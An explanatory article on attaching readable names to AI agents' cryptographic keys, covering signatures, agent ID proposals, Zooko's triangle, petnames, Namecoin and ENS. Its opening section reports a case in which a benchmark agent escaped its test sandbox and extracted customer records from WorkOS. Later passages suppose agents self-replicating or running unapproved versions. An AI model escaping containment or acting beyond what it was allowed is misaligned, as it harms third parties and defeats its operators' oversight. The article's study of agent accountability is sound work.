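# Human-readable names for AI agents' cryptographic keys, and whether they show people which system they are dealing with

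## What would a name have to tell people about an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that sends messages, buys things or calls other software services on someone's behalf, often with nobody watching each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. People who encounter an unfamiliar agent usually have no dependable way to learn who operates it or which system it is. Engineers can already give an agent a cryptographic key to identify itself to other computers, but these keys are long strings of random-looking characters that people cannot read or remember. Several groups therefore propose attaching a short, readable name to the key, much as a domain name stands in for a numerical internet address.

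On 30 October 2026 WorkOS, a company that sells login and identity software, noticed that something had extracted customer records in bulk from an internal tool for its sales staff. WorkOS's first public notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported the use of an AI-assisted framework for attacking computer systems and named no owner. A security researcher then wrote in and accepted responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with a tool called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. It had first got into the sales tool on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. The researcher supplied request details and timestamps, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to the logs. In *Every Agent Needs a Name*,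 a CircleID commentary of 10 November, Alan Wallace pointed out that WorkOS had not found the owner itself, because the agent crossed a company boundary without carrying anything to identify who was responsible for it.

The tool was open to the public internet and accepted a guessable credential meant for local development. Better controls on either point could have kept the agent out, named or not. But the owner was not malicious, and if the test software had attached a checkable name to every request by default, WorkOS could have contacted the researcher on 30 October instead of waiting for a letter. A malicious owner would have left the name off, so names help most with honest accidents and with services that are prepared to turn unnamed agents away.

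### Keys, signatures and fingerprints

A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. A signature is a value computed from the message and the private key. If anyone changes even one character of the message after it is signed, the check fails. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, uses 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures, according to Josefsson's specification.

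The signature scheme uses a fixed point *B* on a particular curve, known to everyone, and a rule for adding points. The private key yields a secret number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, which is *B* added to itself *a* times. Computing *A* from *a* is quick, but recovering *a* from *A* is infeasible for ordinary computers. To sign a message, the holder takes a one-off secret number *r* and computes *R* = *rB*. The holder then computes *h* by putting *R*, *A* and the message through a hash function, which turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The signature is *R* together with *S* = *r* + *ha* (modulo the size of the group of points). The person or program checking it tests whether *SB* = *R* + *hA*. The two sides are equal because *SB* = *rB* + *haB*, and without *a* nobody can feasibly find an *S* that passes. In test values from the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*,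 an empty message and a one-byte message each have a signature of 128 hexadecimal characters, with no visible likeness between the two.

Suppose that Acme, an invented travel company, runs a booking agent, and a hotel wants proof that the party writing to it holds Acme's private key. The exchange could go like this:

1. The hotel's software picks a long random number that it has never used before and sends it as a challenge.
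2. The agent puts that number, the hotel's address and the time into a message and signs the message with its private key.
3. The agent sends back the signature. The private key stays where it is.
4. The hotel's software rebuilds the message and checks the signature against Acme's public key.

The fresh number prevents an eavesdropper from reusing a recorded answer. The hotel's address is there to keep an impostor from passing the hotel's challenge to the real agent and presenting the reply as its own. The exchange shows the hotel only that the other side can use the private key matching this public key. The hotel needs separate evidence that the key belongs to Acme.

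Agents already do a one-way version of this on the open web. *Chasing Signatures*, an August 2025 engineering post by the ticket seller SeatGeek, describes requests from ChatGPT agent, the OpenAI product that browses websites for its users. The agent chooses its own random number, adds the time and an expiry one hour later, and signs these along with the site's address and the path of the page. Checking the signature took SeatGeek 600 to 900 microseconds per request. The table shows the public key from that post next to the corresponding name. The other row comes from Codeberg, a site where programmers store code.

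| Name a person can read | String the software checks |
|---|---|
| chatgpt.com | 7F_3jDlxaquwh291MiACkcS3Opq88NksyHiakzS-Y1g (public key) |
| codeberg.org | mIlxA9k46MmM6qdJOdMnAQpzGxF4WIVVL+fj+wZbw0g (fingerprint) |

A fingerprint is a short hash of a public key, which people or programs use to compare keys. Codeberg asks its users to compare the fingerprint on their screen with a published list before they connect. The list has three entries for the one name because the site has three kinds of key. A fingerprint is much quicker to read than an older, bulkier kind of key, but an Ed25519 key and its usual hash are both 32 bytes long, so a person has to read 43 meaningless characters either way.

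### A short name in place of the key

The proposed remedy is a binding, a published record that links a name to a public key. A traveller would see the name travel@acme.example, and nobody would have to look at the key. A resolver, the software or service that looks up names, would fetch the key from the binding, and the traveller's software would then run the challenge.

ChatGPT's web agents already come close to this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request from the company's cloud browser carries the name "https://chatgpt.com", and a website can download the matching public keys from a fixed address on that domain. People don't have to check the key by eye, but they do have to rely on the link between the name and the key. Anyone who can change the record of that link, or make a resolver return a different key, can pass the challenge under somebody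 else's name. Here the protection comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), the delegated directory of internet names, and so from the authorities that run it. Designers of naming systems have long disputed whether a name can be readable, secure and free of such an authority all at once.

### Five meanings of "which system"

A person who asks which system they are dealing with may want any of five answers, and WorkOS had a use for all five.

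| Meaning | What a person would want it for | In the WorkOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable operator | Complaint, compensation, a request to stop | Whom to telephone |
| Network address | Reaching the agent, or blocking it | Which traffic to cut off |
| Declared software version | Checking for approval or known faults | Which release let the agent escape |
| Model weights | Knowing whose test results apply | Which model chose these actions |
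| Running instance | Tracing one course of events | Which run took the records, and whether it was still going |

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and task.

The five answers often vary independently of one another. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that network addresses do not reliably identify an instance, because an address may change from day to day and several users may share one. When two companies run identical weights, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat the two deployments as a single identity at the level of the model, even where different instructions make them behave differently. They add that one configuration of an agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes.

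Another problem with the version is that it is often just a label. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator who permits only version 2.1 in some field and catches an agent secretly running a test release of version 3.0 because the version tags do not match. This works if the tag comes from a measurement of the running software, but a dishonest operator who enters the tag by hand can enter 2.1.

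A naming scheme can be judged by how many of the five it settles, and chatgpt.com settles about one. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in the network company's public directory of bots, lists OpenAI as the operator. It also classes access to the agent as "intermediary", which means that end users can control what it does. The name therefore identifies the company that runs the agent but not the customer who instructed it. It doesn't identify an instance either. The developer Simon Willison
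published on his weblog the headers of a request that ChatGPT agent had signed a week before the one in SeatGeek's post, and both requests have the same key identifier. The name also doesn't specify the version or weights, and OpenAI could replace the model without invalidating any signatures.

### Authority and good behaviour

Identification is also different from permission. The WorkOS tool failed to separate the two, since its guessable credential let the agent in without identifying anyone. A signature can identify an agent without showing that it has permission. The hotel may be certain that it is talking to travel@acme.example and still not know whether a particular customer agreed to a three-night booking. To know that, it needs a grant of authority, such as an access token that can be traced back to the customer. Otsuka and colleagues treat this "delegated" identity separately from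 the identity of the model, the agent or the running process. They argue that permissions should get narrower, never wider, each time one agent hands work to another. They find no deployed standard for checking a chain of several such handovers.

A name also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. The same model weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential establishing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do next. SeatGeek kept all its other defences running because a compromised or badly built agent can send a fraudulent request with a valid signature.

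Marks of approval can even mislead people. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because sites with more to hide had more reason to want a seal. Operators of questionable agents would have the same reason to want respectable-looking names.

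### The case for identifying each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the most developed early argument for identifying AI systems. The paper notes that a user may be unable to check whether a system holds a safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an accident, and it may be unclear whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system. It also notes that identifiers provide this kind of information in other fields. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident history, and a serial number makes it possible to recall a faulty product.

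An ID in their sense consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to an instance. The attributes can be any information relevant to that instance, such as the name of the company that runs it, a document describing the system, or a list of earlier incidents. The proposal is distinctive in its focus on the instance, which they define by a context window (the text a model is working from) and an initial user, so it is roughly one chat session. They chose the instance because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. An ID for the model alone would not distinguish the hijacked session from the others.

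An identifier scheme has to define what counts as a separate instance. Chan and colleagues suggest the format system_identifier:instance_identifier, where the first half is the same for every instance of a system. A new chat gets a new second half, as does a branch that begins when a user regenerates an answer and continues from there. They tentatively propose that a saved session keep its old ID when the user reloads it, since its history still matters. Further training of the model would change the first half.

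IDs would also link an instance to any others it creates. In one of their scenarios, a user sets up an agent to make scam calls, the agent creates helpers through several companies, and the police follow the links from a helper back to the original. They acknowledge that the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the addresses, so in this case IDs would save time but might not let the police do anything they couldn't do already.

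A recipient can rely on an ID only if it arrived unaltered, the claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance in question, and the recipient trusts the author. Encrypted connections protect against alteration in transit, and signatures protect against forged authorship. One proposal for preventing someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is to bind the ID cryptographically to each output. That proposal does not address whether the recipient trusts the author, which is where a readable name would have to help. The ID is a string meant for machines, so a person who receives one with a valid signature still has to know whose signature it is and whether that party is the one they meant to deal with.

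The proposal is weakest for people who run agents themselves, with no company to issue the ID, and the paper leaves the practical details of that case to later work. The WorkOS agent seems to be such a case. IDs also reduce privacy, because services could track them from site to site as they track cookies. The paper therefore recommends only limited experiments where the stakes are high, such as large payments or contact with real people, and slower service rather than exclusion for agents that present no ID.

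### What has followed

In their 2025 follow-up, Chan and colleagues divided the task into three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, certification supports claims about the agent's properties, and the agent ID holds the results for one instance. The link to a person need not be public, since an intermediary could keep the record and release it when there is good reason.

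Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that the instance is the right thing to count. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI actor with coherent goals. They place the 2024 proposal among those that could solve only the thin problem. In their opening story, a user starts an agent from a phone app, and it makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection. Other companies' agents join in, and months later no one can say how many actors there were. The copies may share one goal or work against each other, and numbering them would not show which. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate for each official act. They want thick identity so that the law can penalise the AI itself, but thin identity is probably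 enough for someone, such as a traveller, who wants a refund or an explanation.

There is also disagreement about who should see an agent's identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that keeps agents accountable but discloses their identity only to a lawfully authorised authority, not to any business party. That would help the police in a case like WorkOS's, but it would not help a person who wants to know, before paying, whose agent is asking for the money.

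Adoption has lagged behind the proposals. In November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such frameworks would work at scale. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues collected in April 2026, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. Some large providers have gone further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google Cloud now gives each agent on one of its platforms a separate identity tied to a trusted runtime environment, so that an agent cannot reuse stolen credentials. This protects a company's own systems but does not give outsiders an identity they can read.

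Two projects aim to serve outsiders. The Agent Name Service began at the domain registrar GoDaddy, and the Linux Foundation formally took it on on 10 November 2026. Its rival, DNSid, came from the domain-registry firm Identity Digital and would tie each agent to an existing domain name. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, joined DNSid's advisers in July (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). Both projects build on the DNS, so its registries are the authority behind every name.

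## Can a name be readable, secure and free of a central authority at once?

The argument over whether names need a registry usually starts from *Names*, a short draft that the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn put online in October 2001 with the subtitle "Distributed, Secure, Human-Readable: Choose Two". Wilcox-O'Hearn doubted that any system of names could have all three properties, a conjecture engineers now call Zooko's triangle.

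### The three properties

The essay calls a namespace (a whole set of names) distributed if no central authority can control it, and secure if an attacker cannot force a lookup to return an incorrect value. Whether a value is incorrect depends on a rule about who owns which name, and that rule has to be the same for everyone. Names are human-usable if people can remember them, a looser definition than the other two. The essay gives examples of systems that have two of these three properties.

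| Properties | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and human-usable | DNS | Everyone has to trust a hierarchy with one authority at the top |
| Distributed and human-usable | Plain-word names on Freenet, a peer-to-peer publishing network | Anyone can point any name at anything, at any time |
| Distributed and secure | Directory names in the Self-Certifying File System | The names contain key identifiers that people cannot memorise |

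The Self-Certifying File System needs no authority because its names are self-certifying identifiers, which software can compute from a public key. Suppose Acme's booking agent had the hash of its public key as its name. The hotel's software could then get the key from any source, even an attacker's server, and check it by hashing it and comparing the result with the name. A false key would give a different hash, so an attacker could block the lookup but could not substitute another key. Acme could also move the agent to a new address under the same name by signing the new address with the private key, but it could not replace a stolen key without changing the name.

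Such an identifier still gives the hotel no reason to trust its holder. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI agents that hand work to one another, makes this objection to decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a web standard for identities that people can issue to themselves. A DID may certify its own key, but the verifier needs an outside reason to trust the DID, and this tends to bring back a central authority.

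Wilcox-O'Hearn did not claim to have a proof. Wilcox-O'Hearn invited readers to show that the essay was wrong, and asked anyone who tried to start by stating the rule that decides who owns a name.

### Why a short name cannot certify a key

Shortening the hash makes it easier for people to use, but also makes it easier for an attacker to find another key that matches it. Suppose a name carries *n* bits of the hash of Acme's key. An attacker generates key pairs and hashes each public key until one matches the name. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the search takes about 2ⁿ attempts on average. The attacker doesn't need to work out Acme's private key, since any key with the same short name will do.

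At a billion keys a second, 40 bits take 2⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Doubling the length to 80 bits raises this to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 38 million years. Software can write the bits as ordinary words to make them easier to read. Each word from a list of 2,048 encodes 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

| Bits of the hash in the name | Average search at a billion keys a second | Words needed |
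|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 4 |
| 64 | 585 years | 6 |
| 80 | 38 million years | 8 |
| 128 | about 10²² years | 12 |

A full 256-bit fingerprint would need 24 words.

A readable name can hold roughly 40 bits. *Global Namespace for People (Part 4)*, a 2011 post on the weblog Continuations, estimates that a username of up to 20 characters carries about two bits per character, which allows for more than a trillion names. That is enough names for everyone on Earth, but far too few to stop an attacker from searching for a key that matches one of them. travel@acme.example is weaker still, because Acme chose the words for their meaning and they carry no bits of the key. An attacker needs only one key pair and a way to change the binding between the name and the key.

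Even the 80-bit figure assumes that people check every character. In a mailing-list exchange about a 16-character fingerprint, Donald (2013, *Squaring Zooko's triangle*) pointed out that an attacker needs only about 2⁵⁰ attempts to match all but four characters. Each character holds five bits, so matching twelve given characters would take 2⁶⁰ attempts, but the attacker can match any of the 1,820 possible sets of twelve. At a billion keys a second, 2⁵⁰ attempts take 13 days.

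Designers can also make each attempt slower. Crowley (2013), in *Squaring Zooko's triangle*, recalled his 2007 proposal toiterate a deliberately slow computation, known as key stretching, which would raise the attacker's work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸⁸. With the 2,048-word list, this would give a six-word name the strength of an eight-word one. Sitaker (2021), in *PBKDF content addressing with keyphrase hashcash*, shortens the name to four words, such as "grain-more-state-court", if the owner spends a few thousand dollars on computing to create the phrase. The owner can then add any number of readable names beneath it. An operator could presumably buy one phrase for all its agents, but customers would still have to learn which phrase belongs to Acme.

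### Names made of invented words

Cambridge Clarion's *An idea for public key authentication from a name without certificates* uses invented but pronounceable words. There are far more of these than ordinary words, so each can encode about 32 bits, and four can encode a 128-bit fingerprint. The article gives the example "foupouren tottymouge scourivynd flemiongunge" and compares it with the names in Russian novels.

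To make the name, software hashes the public key together with some information about the owner. It separately hashes the rules for turning bits into invented words, then combines the two results and hashes them again to get a fingerprint, which it spells out using the rules. Including the rules in the hash prevents an attacker from writing new ones that make a false key spell Acme's name, since any change to the rules also changes the fingerprint. The verifier must still check that the rules never give two fingerprints the same name, and the article leaves open how software could do this.

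The article estimates the risk from an attacker who can compute 149 × 10¹⁸ hashes a second, as fast as all the world's Bitcoin miners combined in May 2021. If 8.6 billion people had such names, this attacker would match one of the names about once every eight years. The attacker would complete an 80-bit search in two and a quarter hours, so the 38 million years in the table applies only to an attacker with modest equipment.

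Owners can get one meaningful word by searching for it. Acme could expect to find a name that begins with "acme" after changing a spare number in the input about 4.3 billion times. Anyone else could do the same, in about four seconds at a billion attempts a second. Only the other three words would distinguish the two names, so they provide almost all the security, but they have no meaning and are the ones people are least likely to remember. A later Cambridge Clarion article gives the example "Benjamin Egesianky Rehippy Depiraund Hakuss", where the familiar first name likewise does little to tell one Benjamin from another.

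Operators could abuse the scheme as well. Anyone who generated and stored about 2⁶⁴ names would probably find two keys with the same name. A dishonest operator could sign an agreement with one key and later produce the other to deny having signed, which would matter to a customer who wants a refund. The proposal leaves open whether this flaw is fatal.

### Swartz's shared ledger

Another approach keeps the name short and puts the security into a public record. On 5 January 2011 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky wrote to the programmer Aaron Swartz that peer-to-peer replacements for the DNS all fail against a Sybil attack. Kaminsky (2011) argued that such systems let strangers join and direct traffic, and that in this attack one stranger might pretend to be a hundred thousand. Swartz published a reply the same week.

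Swartz imagined a document called the scroll, with every participant keeping a copy. Each line contains a name, a key and a filler number. The hash of everything from the top of the scroll to the end of that line must begin with a set number of zero bits, *N*. Nobody can predict a hash, so whoever adds a line has to try about 2ᴺ filler numbers. To look up a name, software asks other participants for their scrolls, takes the longest valid one, and uses the first line with that name, ignoring any later claims to it.

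To steal a name, an attacker would have to redo its line and every line after it, which takes far more computing power than the rest of the network has. Even if the attacker managed this, computers that already hold the old scroll would reject the replacement, because they accept only additions. Creating a hundred thousand false identities would not help, because it would not give the attacker any more computing power.

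Computers joining for the first time are more exposed because they have no old scroll to compare with. One that joins through an attacker's machines may receive a forged scroll. Swartz saw no way around this and replied that even a centralised system requires people to know one honest starting point. That seems right, but it means that part of the security has to come from outside the scroll.

Swartz's response to the conjecture met the essay's requirements. He stated an ownership rule (the first claim wins) and described a system that enforces it for names of any wording without an appointed authority. *IPFS and Friends* (2021), a survey of peer-to-peer data networks, repeats his argument. The only apparent solution it finds among the systems it compares is one system's use of the Ethereum Name Service, a blockchain naming system.

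Others think the ledger only changes the trade-off. According to *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* (2014), it replaces absolute security with agreement that is eventually reached if there are not too many traitors. *Cheating Zooko's Triangle?* finds the same limit in an earlier proposal, Nick Szabo's *Secure Property Titles* of 1998, whose guarantees fail once a large enough share of the participants cheat. In *Namecoin*, a mailing-list discussion, elijah (2014) went further and called a single global log itself a central authority, which people feel better about because a majority vote produces it.

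Some evidence supports the objection. Rand (2017), in *Case Study*, reports that three groups of miners had each held about 80% of the computing power behind Namecoin for a time. Namecoin is a naming system that grew out of a separate proposal in the Bitcoin community. None of the groups seems to have stolen names, but during those periods the security of the names depended on one group choosing not to steal them.

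Swartz's reply is therefore best read as refuting Wilcox-O'Hearn's claim only under certain conditions. A name can have all three properties as long as no party or alliance controls most of the computing power and newcomers can find honest participants. If one party does gain control, the namespace is no longer distributed in Wilcox-O'Hearn's sense. Instead of trusting a registry, people who use the ledger trust that power over the consensus stays spread out, which few of them can check.

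A second difficulty would remain even if the consensus were perfect. If a fraudster registers "acme-travel" an hour before Acme does, every honest computer will return the fraudster's key, which is the correct answer under the ownership rule. Natanael (2015), in *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, explains that a consensus system has no trusted source of facts about the outside world. It can record that the holder of a key made a statement, but it cannot establish that the holder is a particular travel company.

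Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part VI* adds that a company that loses its private key loses its name, and that a trademark owner cannot recover a name from someone who registered it first. A system can deal with both problems by letting a group of trusted people sign transfers against the holder's will. Its users then have to ask how well that group would resist pressure, much the same question they already have about the DNS.

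### Petnames

Wilcox-O'Hearn's own solution was a program on the user's device that would store the unreadable, self-certifying identifiers and show a private, readable name for each. Designers call these names petnames. The idea spread mostly by word of mouth until Marc Stiegler, a visiting researcher at HP Labs, wrote an introduction to it. The introduction was welcomed in Financial Cryptography (2005) as the first formal account.

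*Pet Names* reproduces Stiegler's definitions, which distinguish a key from two kinds of name. A nickname is what the key's owner would like people to call it, and any number of owners may choose the same one. A petname is what one user calls the key. In that user's list, each petname refers to exactly one key and each key has exactly one petname. The nickname can help people find a key or think of a petname, but it has no role in security.

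A phone's contact list already works much like this, as *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out. The screen shows "Mom" when a certain number calls, and nobody minds that other people's phones show "Mom" for other numbers. With keys in place of phone numbers, a traveller could save the key of Acme's agent as "Holiday bookings". If an impostor later wrote from travel@acrne.example, with an r and an n in place of the m, the software would find no entry for the impostor's key and would not show the petname. It compares keys, not spelling, so a better imitation would not change the result. The traveller would still have to notice that the petname was missing.

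This is a stricter idea of security than that of the 2001 essay, which counted the DNS as secure because a lookup returns the registered owner's record. The abstract of Stiegler's paper, quoted in Bruce Schneier's blog post *Petnames* (2006), cites domain names as an example of insecure names because criminals were deceiving so many people with fake sites. Stiegler's version is more useful to a person dealing with an unfamiliar agent, because a correct record for acrne.example doesn't help someone who meant to look up acme.example.

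Petnames are weak at first contact, when the user's list has no entry yet. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues rely on introductions to fill this gap. In their example, a stranger calls Ben, and his phone shows "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym", meaning that his friend Alyssa has saved the number under that name. A directory of checked businesses can make introductions in the same way, and so can the DNS, which becomes one of several sources that the user can keep or drop.

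Later a pizzeria calls Ben, and none of his sources has its number. His phone can show only the name that came with the call, with a 2 added because he already knows another branch. Ben answers and agrees to mushrooms instead of olives, because he sees no reason anyone would lie about that. A traveller about to pay an unfamiliar agent would have more reason to worry about being deceived.

Wilcox-O'Hearn accepted other drawbacks of petnames. People cannot usefully say theirs aloud to one another, and a company cannot print one on a billboard. *Password-authenticated Decentralized Identities* (2020) warns that users also have to keep the links between petnames and keys correct, which is troublesome when keys change or one party has several. If Acme replaced its key without using the old one to sign the new one, the traveller's software would not recognise the real agent.

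Some recent designs leave out readable names. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a scheme for key-based identities that works offline, deliberately leaves them to applications. It describes as an open problem how labels could help people without weakening the security of the identifiers.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) makes the more confident claim that the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, a distributed directory for AI agents, achieves all three properties in the triangle by using signed records to attach readable labels to hashes. But the security applies to the hash. A label is only as reliable as whoever signed the record, so a person who searches for "Acme travel" still has to decide whose signature to trust.

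### Shared names or private lists

In March 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues told a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, that the triangle rests on two mistaken definitions. In *Why Naming Matters* (2026), they say that it treats decentralisation as the absence of any coordination over names, when what matters is how widely control is spread. They also say that it requires a name to prove its own link to a key, which forces the name to be the key or a hash of it. Anyone who accepts both definitions will get unreadable identifiers.

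They argue instead that decentralised trust depends on names that are globally unique and meaningful. If trust is decentralised, each person or organisation chooses whose word to accept, so people have to understand who is vouching for whom. A person can judge the statement that ucla.edu vouches for alice.ucla.edu by asking whether the university has authority over that name, but has no basis for judging the same statement about two hashes. Zhang and colleagues therefore define identity as a name plus a key. They would give every AI agent a DNS name and let each organisation decide which signatures it accepts as proof of the key.

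The criticism fits some later versions of the triangle better than the original. Wilcox-O'Hearn defined "distributed" by who can control the namespace, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues want. He also counted the DNS as secure, although its names contain no keys. But he doubted that names could be secure without a central authority unless the names themselves could be used to verify their link to a key, and the DNS does not disprove this. Zhang and colleagues accept that top-level domains such as .com must be centrally coordinated. In effect, they argue that this much central control is tolerable if trust in keys is separate from it.

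How tolerable it is depends on what the parties above Acme can do. Educated Guesswork knows of no case of the United States using the DNS root to take over a name, but governments do seize individual domains through the companies that register them, and whoever controls a seized domain can run a replica of the old site. A hotel that took Acme's key straight from the DNS could not reject the new holder's key, but in Zhang and colleagues' design, a hotel that had chosen its own source of proof for Acme's key presumably could.

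Zhang and colleagues also point out that supposedly decentralised alternatives often rely on central services. One kind of DID, did:web, resolves through the DNS. Another stores its records on the Ethereum blockchain, but most software reads them through a commercial provider.

In the meeting's chat log (IETF, 2026), the network engineer Christian Huitema raised a good objection. Someone looking for Lixia Zhang might find lixia.example.net and lixia.example.com, and nothing in either name shows which is the right person. Huitema argued that names mean less the easier they are to create, and that companies selling domains have a commercial reason to check buyers as little as possible. Dirk Kutscher, one of the four presenters, agreed that people need information about the identity as well as the name. The problem would grow with the billions or trillions of agents that the presenters expect.

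Hardman (2024), in *Zooko and Houdini*, rejects the search for a universal readable name. People do not speak network protocols, so Hardman sees no reason for a protocol's identifiers to be readable, and would leave readability to each user's address book. One user can list a person as "Mom" and another can list her as "Regina Q. Public" without conflict, because each looks only in their own list. Hardman also criticises Swartz's assumption that a name is friendly because its owner can choose any string. "Alice" is unhelpful to somebody who knows a different Alice, and a name in an unfamiliar script may be impossible to type or read aloud.

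Hardman is persuasive about agents that a person already deals with, but a private list helps less when people need to discuss an agent with others. A traveller who wants to warn friends about a fraudulent agent, or report it to a regulator, cannot identify it by the name in their own list, such as "Holiday bookings". Software could attach the key to the report, but a newspaper or radio programme would still need a name that its audience recognises.

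The two approaches can also work together. *Cheating Zooko's Triangle?* suggests using a global naming system to fill a personal address book, which would keep working even if the global system later failed. A traveller could look up travel@acme.example once, save the key under a private name, and use the saved key from then on. A registry that later changed the record could not redirect this traveller, but a false answer to the first lookup would put an impostor's key in the address book under a name the traveller trusts.

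## How do blockchain naming systems tie a name to a key?

A traveller who saves an agent's key under a private name still needs the first lookup to return the right key. Swartz's scroll was a sketch of a public record that could return it without a registry. Namecoin, an early working version, started three months later, in April 2011. *namecoin a dns alternative based on bitcoin* (2011), a blog post from that May, gives as the motive that the groups that control DNS servers can take names from their owners. Namecoin and the later, larger Ethereum Name Service (ENS) store the links between names and keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend in batches called blocks.

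### Registering a name in Namecoin

In 2015 Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, in *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, set out how registration works. If Acme wanted the name "acme", it would go through these steps:

1. Acme's software hashes the name together with a random number and publishes only the hash. This is a commitment to a name that nobody else can read yet.
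2. Acme waits while miners add 12 more blocks, which takes about two hours at the usual ten minutes a block.
3. Acme publishes the name, the random number and the first value for the record, such as its agent's public key. Miners check that the name and number give the earlier hash and that nobody else holds the name.
4. From then on, Acme can change the value, renew the name or transfer it by publishing a signed update.
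5. If 36,000 blocks (about 250 days) pass without an update, the name expires and anyone can claim it.

The wait protects Acme from people who watch the network for new claims. If Acme announced the name at once, a watcher could copy the claim and try to get it into a block first. Under these rules, the watcher learns the name only at step 3 and would then need a commitment that is already 12 blocks old. According to the Namecoin project's list of common questions, a thief would have to reverse at least 12 blocks to take the name at that point. Without the random number, a watcher could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. These rules don't help Acme if somebody else has already registered "acme".

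The owner's private key, which signs updates to the name's record, can be different from the agent's. Acme can keep the owner's key offline and put only the agent's public key in the record, which has room for 520 bytes. If someone steals the agent's private key, Acme can publish a new public key and keep the name, which it could not do with a self-certifying identifier. But anyone who steals the owner's key can take control of the name.

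Registration was expensive at first, to discourage people from claiming all the good names. The fee started at 50 namecoins and halved about every two months until it rounded to zero. To register a name now, Acme would give up 0.01 namecoin and pay a small transaction fee, and someone registering ten thousand names would pay the same rate for each.

### Registering a name in ENS

ENS has run since 2017 on Ethereum, a blockchain that also stores programs called contracts. Every participating computer runs these contracts in the same way. One contract, the registry, lists each name with its owner and its resolver. In ENS, a resolver is a contract that stores the name's records and returns them on request. Another contract, the registrar, assigns names that end in .eth.

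ENS's *ETH Registrar*, part of the project's technical documentation, describes a procedure much like Namecoin's but faster:

1. Acme's software hashes the name, Acme's Ethereum address, the length of the registration and a random 32-byte secret, and publishes the hash.
2. Acme waits at least 60 seconds and at most 24 hours.
3. Acme reveals the details and pays the rent. A four-letter name such as acme.eth costs $160 a year, a three-letter name $640, and anything longer $5.
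4. Acme chooses a resolver and stores its agent's address or public key there.
5. Anyone can renew the name by paying more rent, whether or not they own it.
6. If nobody renews it, Acme has 90 days after the expiry date to do so before others can buy it.

The commitment does not reserve the name, and according to ENS's support pages, anyone else who finishes registering first will get it. But the hash is computed partly from Acme's address, so someone who sees it cannot copy it and use it to register the name for themselves.

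After the 90 days, a buyer has to pay a premium on top of the rent. The premium starts at about $100 million and halves every day, falling to about $98,000 after ten days, $3,000 after fifteen and zero after 21. It is meant to stop buyers from profiting just by having the fastest software when a name comes free. An impostor who expected to take more than $3,000 from Acme's customers could afford acme.eth after fifteen days.

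To look up a name, software first converts it to a fixed-length value. With *H* for Ethereum's hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the steps for acme.eth are:

- node(eth) = *H*(32 zero bytes ‖ *H*("eth"))
- node(acme.eth) = *H*(node(eth) ‖ *H*("acme"))

The software looks up the resolver for node(acme.eth) in the registry, then queries that resolver for the record. The record usually holds an Ethereum address, which for an ordinary account is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the account's public key. The verifier can therefore check the agent's key against the address as it would against a key fingerprint. Because the address is 160 bits long, an attacker cannot feasibly find another key that matches it.

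### Who can change the ENS contracts

According to ENS, a contract called the root owns the registry, and the root is owned by the wallet of the ENS DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members vote with tokens. Through the root, the DAO could replace the registrar for an ending and so reassign the names under it, but whoever holds an ending can lock it permanently to prevent this. A participant in the ENS forum discussion *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers* explained that .eth was the only ending locked this way at the time. The DAO therefore cannot use the root to take acme.eth away from Acme.

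The DAO does have power over renewals. In its first proposal, which ENS has published, it asked for control over the yearly price of each length of name. It also controls which contracts can register and renew names, as a participant in another forum discussion, *ENS Labs development proposal*, pointed out. A hostile majority could presumably make renewal unaffordable and wait for a name to lapse. Acme could protect itself by paying many years in advance. One critic in that discussion has paid for decades of registration and transferred the names to an address for which nobody has the key, so that no owner can ever change them. The critic also objects to calling ENS "permissionless" when the DAO has powers that nobody else can acquire.

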